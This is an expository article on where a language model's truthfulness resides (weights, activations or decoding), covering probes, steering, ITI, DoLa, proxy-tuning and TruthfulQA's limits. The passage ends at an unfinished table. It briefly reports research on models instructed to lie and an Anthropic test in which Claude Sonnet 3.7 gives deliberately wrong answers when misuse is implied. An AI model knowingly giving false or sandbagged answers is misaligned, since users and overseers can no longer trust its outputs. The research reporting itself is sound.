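# Where a language model's truthfulness is located: weights, activations or decoding, and why benchmarks cannot tell

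## What does it mean to say that truthfulness is located in weights, activations or decoding?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one to add to the passage, and repeats. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. They answer most simple factual questions correctly and some wrongly, in the same fluent tone. Researchers have tried to raise the share of true answers by training the network further, altering its internal computation while it runs, and changing how the program picks each word.

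The method that makes a model more truthful suggests where the fault was. If further training helps, the fault may have been in the weights, the parameters that training sets. If altering the internal computation helps, it may have been in the activations, the vectors that the model computes from its weights and a particular input. If a new way of picking words helps, it may have been in decoding. People then speak of truthfulness as "located" at one of these levels, but the term is loose, and making it precise requires some detail about how a model arrives at a word.

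### From a question to a word

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, and the common mistake is Sydney.

The model's software splits the question into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer contains two modules. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of the question can pick up something from "Australia"; it consists of many units, called heads, working in parallel. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

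$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Since the layers only ever add, the last state of the stream is the starting vector plus everything the modules wrote into it, a decomposition that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses to trace a prediction back to its parts.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at the final position $T$ by an "unembedding" matrix $U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one score per token, the logit $z_w$, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities (leaving out a normalisation step):

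$$z_w = h_T^{(L)} \cdot U_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

At this point the model has produced only a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the decoding rule turns it into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random from the distribution, usually after dividing the logits by a temperature, and a low temperature favours the most probable token more strongly. Some rules adjust the scores before choosing. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

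Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Sydney" gets a logit of 2.0, "Canberra" gets 1.8, and every other option has negligible probability. The probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" are then 0.55 and 0.45. Greedy decoding outputs "Sydney" every time. Sampling produces "Canberra" in about 45 runs out of 100 at temperature 1, and in about 40 at temperature 0.5.

Because every layer writes into the same stream, one can also apply the output matrix to an earlier state, such as the one after layer 10. This technique is called the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming later layers add nothing. The tuned lens refines this method by first learning a correction for each layer, which gives better-calibrated predictions. Huan and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024,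 after telling it to lie about Australia's capital. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" were leading predictions in the middle and late layers at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, before the model had produced any of its answer.

### Truthfulness, honesty and knowledge

Locating truthfulness in a model depends on distinguishing it from honesty. Truthfulness is how reliably a model's statements are true, while honesty is how well they match what the model internally represents as true. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), following earlier work by Zou and colleagues, makes the same distinction, describing an honest model as one that avoids asserting what it does not "believe". A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. If the same model is told to lie and answers "Canberra", its answer is true but dishonest.

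Campbell and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an open model from 2023, easy statements to classify as true or false. Its accuracy could exceed 95% with honest prompts and often fell below 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score near zero requires the model to identify the correct answer and then give the opposite. This sort of gap can appear without explicit orders to lie. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user means to misuse the answer.

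Knowledge is the hardest of the three terms, and a claim about what a model "knows" means little until someone attaches a measurement to it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define it through ranking. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, choose a function $S$ that uses the model to score answers, and count how often the correct one wins:

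$$K_q(S) = \text{the share of pairs } (a,\tilde a) \text{ for which } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a).$$

Suppose the candidates are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. If $S$ ranks Canberra below Sydney but above the other two, then $K_q = 2/3$. $S$ may be external, using only the model's token probabilities, or internal, using its activations. Hidden knowledge exists when some internal function scores higher, by a significant margin, than every external one.

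*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines encoding and knowing a fact by a model's behaviour alone. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the missing piece when shown the passage that originally led up to it, with more than half of its graded attempts correct on at least one of two such tasks. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. By these definitions, a model can encode a fact without knowing it.

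### Three explanations of "Sydney"

Suppose a model answers "Sydney". Three explanations are on offer, and each could turn out to be false.

A false answer comes from the **weights** if the parameters do not store the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or if they store the falsehood that Sydney is. Successful training can store such a falsehood. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the text the model learned from, so a model that learns the text better may repeat the error more often. If the fact is missing, no phrasing or context should elicit "Canberra" more often than guessing would. A model that completes a passage about the Australian parliament with the right city therefore does store the fact, but it may also store the falsehood, since the same weights can hold both.

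Calderon and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. So for well-documented facts, only a small share of these models' errors comes from facts missing from the weights. Wikipedia is about the most favorable source for such a test, and we can infer little from these results about obscure facts that barely appear in the training text.

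**Activations.** On this explanation, the weights store enough, and the model computes a signal that separates the true answer from the false one on this question, but the later layers do not use it. The usual way to test this is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) fitted a probe to each attention head in the form $p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle\theta, x\rangle)$, where $x$ is the head's activation and $\theta$ is a direction learned from answers labelled true or false. The explanation gains support if a probe trained on other questions rates "Canberra" above "Sydney" in a model that writes "Sydney". It loses its support if no method of reading the activations separates true answers from false ones better than the output probabilities do.

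A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that anything downstream could read it. The logit lens is a stricter test. As *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) points out, high accuracy under the logit lens means that correct answers lie along a direction from which the model itself later decodes. A probe would then succeed too, but a successful probe does not guarantee high accuracy under the lens. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used the lens to sort false answers by stage. They checked whether the true answer had ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in what the MLP layers wrote at the subject of the question. It had done so in 78% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 33% of those of the older GPT-J. This threshold is generous, since the top 1% for Llama-2 is 320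 tokens, and a true answer could meet it while ranking well below the top.

**Decoding.** The final distribution gives "Canberra" substantial probability, but the decoding rule does not choose it. The simplest example is the 0.55 against 0.45 split above. A less obvious case occurs because decoding rules choose one token at a time. Suppose the first token is "Sydney" with probability 0.40, "Canberra" with 0.35 and "The" with 0.25, and "The" almost always continues as "The city of Canberra". About 60% of the probability is then on true answers, but greedy decoding still writes "Sydney".

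The decoding explanation fails when the model gives the true answer almost no probability, because a decoding rule can only select from the model's distribution. Gekhman and colleagues found such cases in three open models from 2024. For 9% of their questions, a probe-based score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The activation explanation fits those errors much better.

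### Why these are not three separate places

Write $\theta$ now for all the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $D$ for the decoding rule. The whole computation is a chain:

$$h = f(\theta, x), \qquad z = hU, \qquad y = D(z).$$

The weights and input determine the activations, which determine the logits. In a trivial sense, every false answer is due to the weights, since different weights would have given a different answer. Some changes can also be described at more than one level. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* for a common form of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) that adds a matrix $b a^{\top}$ to the output weights of an attention layer. If $o$ is the output of the layer's heads, the residual stream changes by exactly $\langle a, o\rangle\, b$. One can correctly describe this either as changing the weights or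 as adding the vector $b$ to the activations with a strength that depends on the input.

The explanations disagree about the stage at which the true answer is lost. The weights may never have stored it, the activations may have represented it without it affecting the output, or decoding may have selected another answer even though the true one had some probability in the final distribution. These failures can combine, and probably often do. For example, a weakly stored fact can produce a weak signal in the activations, which gives the true answer a probability of 0.45, and greedy decoding then selects a more probable wrong answer. A single model can also fail in different ways on different questions.

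The division into weights, activations and decoding leaves out the prompt, which also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the text around each question. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that contained false answers to other questions, but even an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, with one worked example, produced errors in roughly 4–12% of cases. When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox". The weights and the decoding rule stayed the same. The activations changed, but attributing the error to them would hide the fact that a different wording corrects it. *What Hallucinations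 Have We Measured?* (2026) accounts for this by treating knowledge as accessible when any tested phrasing, instruction or decoding setting elicits the right answer.

### Three senses of "located"

The question "Where in a language model is the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" can be about storage (which weights hold the fact), transmission (which activations carry its effect during a run) or control (where an intervention changes the answer). Researchers have often measured one of these and drawn conclusions about another.

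The standard test of transmission is activation patching: run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and observe how the output changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing. On a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the clean activation $v_{(t,\ell)}$ at one token $t$ and layer $\ell$ (in practice, at several neighbouring layers) and measures the recovery,

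$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised prompt}, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised prompt}).$$

A large recovery means that this activation carries the fact's effect. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which an activation carries a concept that never appears in the text. When the small open model Gemma-3-4B is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it forms an internal "Texas" at the word "Dallas", and swapping that for "California" makes it answer "Sacramento". The swap does not show which weights connected Dallas with Texas.

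Transmission can be a poor guide to control. Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a fact's effect showed up in GPT-J was practically no help in deciding where to edit it. They tested 652 facts with ROME, an editing method that overwrites a fact by altering one MLP weight matrix. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. GPT-J dates from 2021, but there is similar doubt about a single right layer in later models. For edits made in English to Llama-3.1-8B, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that the layer with the best geometric fit to the same fact in Hindi ranged from 4 to 24, and that the most common best layer was best for only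 27 of 82 facts.

Experimenters test control by adding a steering vector $v$ to the activations during generation: $h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The vector is usually the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as prompts that ask for the truth and prompts that ask for a lie. If adding it changes the model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", that establishes control at the layer where it was added. This does not show that truthfulness is located there, because Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits at randomly chosen attention heads often work as well as edits at heads selected using probes.

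### TruthfulQA, the usual yardstick

Much of the work on these remedies reports gains on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues built around imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and each can be answered with a popular misconception ("What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?"). Lin and colleagues first wrote a set of questions and discarded any that GPT-3, the leading model of the time, consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then added 380 without that filter.

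In the generation task, the model writes an answer with greedy decoding, and a human or a specially trained judge model marks it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. Judges therefore also mark whether each answer is informative, and Li and colleagues use the product of the two average scores as their main measure. This product can be slightly misleading, because a model would score 0.25 if half of its answers were true but uninformative and the other half were informative but false, even though none were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues directly reported the share of answers that were both. For the best GPT-3 setting in 2021, 58% of answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative, compared with 94% and 87% for a human.

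The multiple-choice scores use the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers. EvalScope's *truthful qa*, a page of documentation for an evaluation toolkit, lists the two formats under their usual names. In MC1 one correct answer competes with several wrong ones, and in the original procedure the model scores a point if the correct one gets the highest log-probability. MC2 admits several correct answers, and its usual score is the normalised likelihood that Lin and colleagues defined:

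$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{a\ \text{false}} P(a \mid q)}.$$

The model generates no text for either of these two scores, so choosing greedy decoding or sampling doesn't affect them, though it can change the generation score. The later post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, in which the benchmark's creators introduce a two-choice version, says that performance depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which it attributes largely to the training that follows pretraining.

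## Why can changes at three different levels give the same benchmark score?

Two 2023 papers raised the TruthfulQA score of the same small open model, LLaMA-7B, by about the same amount at different levels. *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li et al., 2023) added vectors to the model's activations while it ran, and the score for true and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) left the activations alone and changed the decoding rule, so that it subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's before choosing each token. The score rose from 26.9% to 40.8%.

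Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model and giving it a few-shot prompt, which puts example questions with true answers before the real question. In the table below, the last row comes from Chuang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Li and colleagues.

| Change to LLaMA-7B | Usual description | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | weights | 30.5 | 36.1 | 5.6 |
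| Inference-time intervention | activations | 30.5 | 43.5 | 13.0 |
| Few-shot prompting | prompt | 30.5 | 49.5 | 19.0 |
| Layer-contrast decoding (DoLa) | decoding | 26.9 | 40.8 | 13.9 |

The two groups measured different things, which is one problem with using these scores to conclude that changing activations or decoding works better than changing weights. Their baselines for the same model differ by 3.6 points, and part of that gap seems to come from how they combined the marks for truth and informativeness. Li and colleagues multiplied the two averages. Chuang and colleagues report 30.4% true and 96.3% informative for the unmodified model, which multiply to 29.3%, but their combined score is 26.9%. For the larger LLaMA-33B, the product would be 43.1%, but their combined score is 31.7%. Chuang and colleagues probably counted the answers that were both true and informative, as Lin and colleagues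 did. On Li and colleagues' measure, layer-contrast decoding would have raised the score from 29.3% to 41.4%, a gain of 12 points instead of 14.

The methods also used the benchmark differently. ITI needed TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false, while layer-contrast decoding needed only enough of the benchmark to choose between two ranges of layers, which Chuang and colleagues did by two-fold validation on the multiple-choice questions. So we can't learn much from the difference between 43.5% and 40.8%.

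The more serious problem would remain even if the protocols matched perfectly. "Weights", "activations" and "decoding" in the second column describe how the researchers implemented each change, but the same change often has an equally correct description at another level, as in Wang and Veitch's example of fine-tuning.

### One intervention with two descriptions

ITI is the clearest case. It starts from probes that Li and colleagues fitted to LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. They kept the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. The best probes were right about 83% of the time, according to their summary of the work.

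For each selected head $h$, they then computed a truth direction $t_h$, which points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. They measured $\sigma_h$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. While the model wrote an answer, they added $\alpha\sigma_h t_h$ to the head's output at each token. They set the strength $\alpha$ to 15, which shifted the output fifteen standard deviations along $t_h$.

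Now consider what happens next inside the layer. An attention layer multiplies the output $z_h$ of each head by a matrix $Q_h$ and adds the results to the residual stream. With ITI switched on, the layer adds

$$\sum_h Q_h\,(z_h + \alpha\sigma_h t_h) \;=\; \sum_h Q_h z_h \;+\; \alpha\sum_h \sigma_h Q_h t_h,$$

where $t_h$ is zero for the heads that Li and colleagues did not select. The left side is the activation description: the heads produce their usual outputs, and someone shifts them. On the right, the first sum is what the layer would have added anyway. The second sum contains nothing that depends on the question, since the experimenter fixed $\alpha$, $\sigma_h$ and $t_h$ beforehand and training fixed $Q_h$. It is the same vector for every input at every position, which is exactly what a bias is.

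Li and colleagues point this out themselves. They give the formula for the bias of layer $l$,

$$b_l = \alpha\sum_h \sigma_h Q_h t_h,$$

as a way to build the intervention into the model. LLaMA's attention layers have no output bias to begin with, so the edit fills in a term that had been zero. Biases are weights, so the model after this edit is a model with different weights and ordinary activations, and it computes the same function as the original model with ITI running. The later layers, with all their nonlinear steps, receive the same residual stream in both cases.

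People have released the intervention both as a change to the weights and as a change to the activations. *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, by the first author, likenneth, provides a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with the intervention "baked" into its weights. *honest_llama_7B*, by jujipotle, does the same for the original LLaMA-7B, with the published settings of 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$. *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, by zhengxuanzenwu, provides a file of about 0.14 megabytes that holds only the activation difference, which the user loads on top of an unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat.

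If the file and the edited LLaMA-2 contain the same vectors, both systems will give the same reply to a question, apart from rare differences due to rounding. One example, from the model pages, is whether a cherry tree will grow in your stomach if you swallow a cherry seed. Using the file makes generation take about 1.8 times as long, but no truthfulness benchmark scores running time.

A fixed bias is equivalent to an activation shift only if the shift applies at every position, because a bias acts on every token the model processes, including those of the user's question. Activation interventions can be more selective. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, documentation for a steering toolkit, lists settings that shift all tokens, only those after the prompt, or only the last few. If the shift starts after the prompt, the answer's tokens still draw on unshifted activations from the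 prompt through attention, which a fixed bias cannot reproduce exactly.

In the first table, fine-tuning scored 36.1% and ITI scored 43.5%, but ITI is also a change of weights. The 36.1% is therefore what one training procedure reached with the data it had. Once the model has output biases, some other setting of its weights scores at least 43.5%. The comparison shows which method found a better change, but it can't show whether the model's false answers came from its weights or its activations.

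### The same shift at each level

Decoding can join the equivalence too, and a small invented example shows how. Suppose that a model has only two possible answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" and that its final state has two coordinates, $h = (2, 1)$. The first coordinate is the logit for "Sydney" and the second is the logit for "Canberra". The probability of "Canberra" is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^2 + e^1} = 0.27,$$

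and greedy decoding outputs "Sydney".

An engineer can fix this by changing the weights, giving the output layer a bias of 2 for "Canberra". The logits become 2 and 3, so "Canberra" has probability $e^3/(e^2+e^3) = 0.73$. A second engineer changes the activations instead, adding the steering vector $(0, 2)$ to the final state, which becomes $(2, 3)$. The logits are again 2 and 3. A third engineer changes only the decoding, with a rule that adds 2 to the logit of "Canberra" before sampling. The probability is 0.73 in all three cases, so samples from the systems can't show which level each engineer changed.

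In a real model, a bias or a decoding rule can always copy the effect of a vector added to the final hidden state (after the last normalisation step), because the vector changes each logit by a fixed amount. The reverse usually fails. LLaMA-7B's final state has 4,096 numbers, too few to set the logits of its 32,000 tokens independently. A bias or a decoding rule can raise the logit for "Canberra" by exactly 2 and leave every other logit unchanged, but a steering vector will generally change some of the others as well. The two-answer model doesn't have this limit because it has as many coordinates as tokens.

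All three changes also add the same amount on every question, whereas changing a weight matrix usually adds an amount that depends on the question. Suppose the engineer triples the weight that connects the second coordinate to "Canberra" instead of adding a bias. The logit for "Canberra" goes from $h_2$ to $3h_2$. On the capital question $h_2 = 1$, so the logit rises from 1 to 3 and the probability is again 0.73.

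The next question is "Which Australian city has the famous Opera House?", and the answer is Sydney. Its final state is $(1, 0)$, so "Canberra" again starts with a probability of 0.27, but it is now the false answer. The constant shift of 2 changes the logits for "Sydney" and "Canberra" to 1 and 2, so the model now outputs "Canberra" with probability 0.73. The tripled weight multiplies zero, so the logits stay at 1 and 0 and "Sydney" remains the more likely answer.

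A benchmark with only the capital question would give both changes full marks. Using both questions distinguishes a constant shift from one that depends on the input. But it does not distinguish a change to the activations from a change to the weights, because an activation intervention can also depend on the input. For example, an intervention that adds $2h_2$ to the second coordinate of the state, so that $h_2$ becomes $3h_2$, gives the same answers as the tripled weight on every possible question.

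### How far the equivalence extends

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put these cases into one formula. Many steps in a transformer multiply a vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and add a bias $b$, a so-called affine map. They write an intervention on such a step as

$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer changes both $W$ and $b$. LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, changes only $W$, and restricts $\Delta W$ to a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Steering with a fixed vector changes only $b$. The activation moves by $m(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$ under fine-tuning, by $m\,BAh$ under LoRA and by $m\,\Delta b$ under steering.

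The formula shows that any fixed steering vector applied to such a step is equivalent to a change of weights. Most changes of weights can't be reproduced by a fixed steering vector, because $\Delta W h$ varies with the input. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while the weight matrix has about 16.8 million.

The methods can behave more alike than those counts suggest. Xu and colleagues applied all three, at varying strengths, to one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, two open models from 2024. They measured the log-odds of the model producing a completion with some target trait rather than a matched completion without it. With all three methods, the log-odds rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths, then bent and levelled off. The models' ability to answer the task coherently was highest near zero strength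 and fell as the strength grew in either direction. These curves would therefore be little help in recognising steering from how a model responds to increasing strength. However, the traits included psychopathy and power-seeking but not truthfulness, and models with curves of the same shape can still answer individual questions differently.

Things get less tidy when an intervention happens before a nonlinear step. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked this out for the kind of MLP that most recent models use, which computes

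$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h.$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices. If one adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the input, the output changes by approximately

$$W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h)\odot W_u h\odot (W_g\Delta h) + \phi(W_g h)\odot (W_u\Delta h)\big].$$

Making small changes to the weights instead gives the same expression, with $\Delta W_g\,h$ in place of $W_g\Delta h$ and $\Delta W_u\,h$ in place of $W_u\Delta h$, plus an extra term, $\Delta W_d\,m$. Steering before the MLP therefore has the same form as fine-tuning $W_g$ and $W_u$, but has no term corresponding to fine-tuning $W_d$. Steering after the MLP can supply that term. Even for the terms that do correspond, a single $\Delta h$ has to reproduce the effects of changing two matrices, and there may be no vector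 that does so exactly.

This equivalence is first-order, so it ignores terms that grow with the square of the change. For a relative change of 1%, those terms are of the order of 0.01%. At 30% they are of the order of 9%, which is easily enough to alter an answer. The equivalence also depends on the input, because $h$ and $m$ do, so the $\Delta h$ that reproduces the effect of a given weight change on one question is generally wrong for the next.

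Adila and colleagues also show that some differences between fine-tuning and steering remain no matter how large the changes are. Suppose a block adds the output of an MLP to its input, giving $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is a single number and $F(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the last matrix of the MLP can turn this into $x + aF(x)$, while steering that rescales the block's whole output can turn it into $b\,(x + F(x))$. If fine-tuning sets $a = 3$, an input of 1 gives 4 and an input of −1 gives −1. The original block gives 2 and −1, so steering needs $b = 2$ to match the first output and $b = 1$ to match the second, and it cannot match both.

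So far, this seems to matter little for accuracy. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent steering at the output of each block and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks and models, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Training weights and steering together beat either one alone by up to 3.8%. Two methods that cannot compute the same function could therefore get nearly the same accuracy score.

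There is also an exact translation that always works, though nobody would use it to build a product. Adila and colleagues call it the oracle. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text, subtract one hidden state from the other, and add the difference to the base model:

$$\delta h = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}.$$

Suppose we shift the base model's hidden state to match the fine-tuned model's. If we do this at the last layer, and fine-tuning left the unembedding matrix unchanged, the two models produce identical logits. We can therefore describe almost any fine-tuning as an activation shift, as long as the shift can differ for each input. But computing that shift requires the fine-tuned weights, so when someone says that a gain in truthfulness "can be achieved in activation space", it helps to know where the vectors came from.

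### Training as a way of reweighting answers

For one common type of training, the link between training and decoding is exact in principle. It is less obvious because training changes billions of weights and a decoding rule changes none.

Developers often finish a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to some question, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. To stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The training then looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

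$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution by multiplying each of the base model's probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that they sum to one:

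$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. Put this into $J$, and the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal result of this training is therefore the base model with its answers reweighted by reward.

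In the capital question, the base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.27. If the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2$. This is the same as adding 2 to its logit, so the probability again becomes 0.73.

Rejection sampling can produce the same distribution from the base model. The sampler draws an answer and keeps it if it is "Canberra". If it is "Sydney", the sampler keeps it with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and otherwise draws again. Out of 100 draws, about 27 are "Canberra" and 73 are "Sydney". All 27 of the "Canberra" answers are kept, but only about 10 of the "Sydney" answers are, so 27 of the 37 kept answers, or 73%, are "Canberra". The weights and activations are still those of the base model, and the only extra computation is for the discarded draws.

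Rejection sampling works on whole answers, but it can be converted into a rule that chooses one token at a time, as most decoding rules do. For any unfinished text, let $V$ be the average value of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the base model's possible completions. Adding $\log V$ of the resulting text to the logit of each candidate token, then sampling as usual, gives exactly $\pi^*$. In the earlier example, greedy decoding wrote "Sydney" because the true answers were split between "Canberra" and "The city of Canberra". Because the new rule accounts for what may follow each token, it raises the probability of both openings and lowers the probability of starting with "Sydney" from 0.40 to about 0.08. Computing $V$ exactly would mean going through every possible continuation, so any practical rule has to estimate it.

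A trained model only approximates $\pi^*$, because real training stops after a finite number of steps and has to express its result in one particular network. Reweighting is also limited because it can only multiply the probabilities the base model already assigns. If the base model gave "Canberra" a probability of one in a million, the factor $e^2$ would raise it to about seven in a million. A mild reweighting, from training or decoding, would likewise fail to bring out the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues never saw in 1,000 samples.

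The rejection sampler also needs the reward when it answers, so the program that computes the reward must supply the information, or a guess, that "Canberra" is true. Reinforcement learning puts that information in the model's weights, so the trained model gives the same answers without the program.

### Borrowing the effect of training

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested a practical version of this idea at scale. Their method, proxy-tuning, steers a large untuned model with the help of two small ones, of which one has had further training and the other has not. At each token it adds the difference between the small models' logits to those of the large model:

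$$\tilde z = z_{\text{large}} + \big(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\big).$$

If reinforcement learning had brought the small tuned model exactly to its optimum, the bracket would equal $\log V$ for the small model, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. Proxy-tuning in effect takes the small model's estimate of which tokens lead to highly rewarded answers and applies it to the large model. The match is only approximate because Meta also trained the small model on example conversations.

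The large model was Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, and the small ones were Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding and gave no examples in the prompt. They compared the result with Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta had tuned directly. On TruthfulQA they obtained:

| System | True and informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, directly tuned | 81.3 | 55.9 |
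| 70B, untuned | 53.9 | 42.3 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 79.6 | 68.3 |

In the open-ended test, a decoding change called proxy-tuning raised the 70B model's score by 31 points, putting it ahead of the model whose weights Meta had tuned. Of the proxy-tuned model's answers, 92.3% were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and the two were about equally informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

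Direct tuning may have erased facts, but the multiple-choice results point the other way, with the directly tuned model ahead by 9 points. The 13-billion-parameter models showed the same reversal, with proxy-tuning ahead by 1.6 points on open-ended answers and behind by 4.2 on multiple choice. If direct tuning had only erased facts, we would expect it to do worse in both formats. The two 70B systems clearly compute different functions, and the benchmark can detect this, but which system looks more truthful depends on the answer format.

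It is also unclear whether the truthfulness came from the large model's decoding. The 70B model's weights stayed the same, but the offset comes from changes to the weights of a 7B model. That tuned 7B model scored 81.3% on its own, 3.8 points below the combined system, so whatever makes the answers truthful is mostly available without the 70B model. One could describe the combined system equally well as a new decoding rule for the large model or as one larger network with some of its weights tuned.

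The inference one may draw from a successful decoding rule depends on whether the rule uses only the model's own logits. Greedy choice and a lower temperature can only select from the model's own distribution, but a rule that adds logits from another network can go beyond it. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on maths problems whose solutions end with the answer after four hash signs. The large models had not been tuned on that format, yet more than 99.7% of their proxy-tuned solutions followed it, so the logit offset from the small model can raise the probability of tokens that are extremely unlikely under the large model.

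In another experiment, they improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events using small Llama-2 models and only the five highest log-probabilities that its interface returned at each step. The facts GPT-3.5 lacked must have come from the tuned small model. Under the labels in the first table, this would be a decoding method, but GPT-3.5 presumably answered wrongly because its weights did not contain the facts.

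### What closer testing could still reveal

Some of these equivalences hold exactly and others only roughly, so the following table sets out the conditions.

| Two descriptions | Match | Condition |
|---|---|---|
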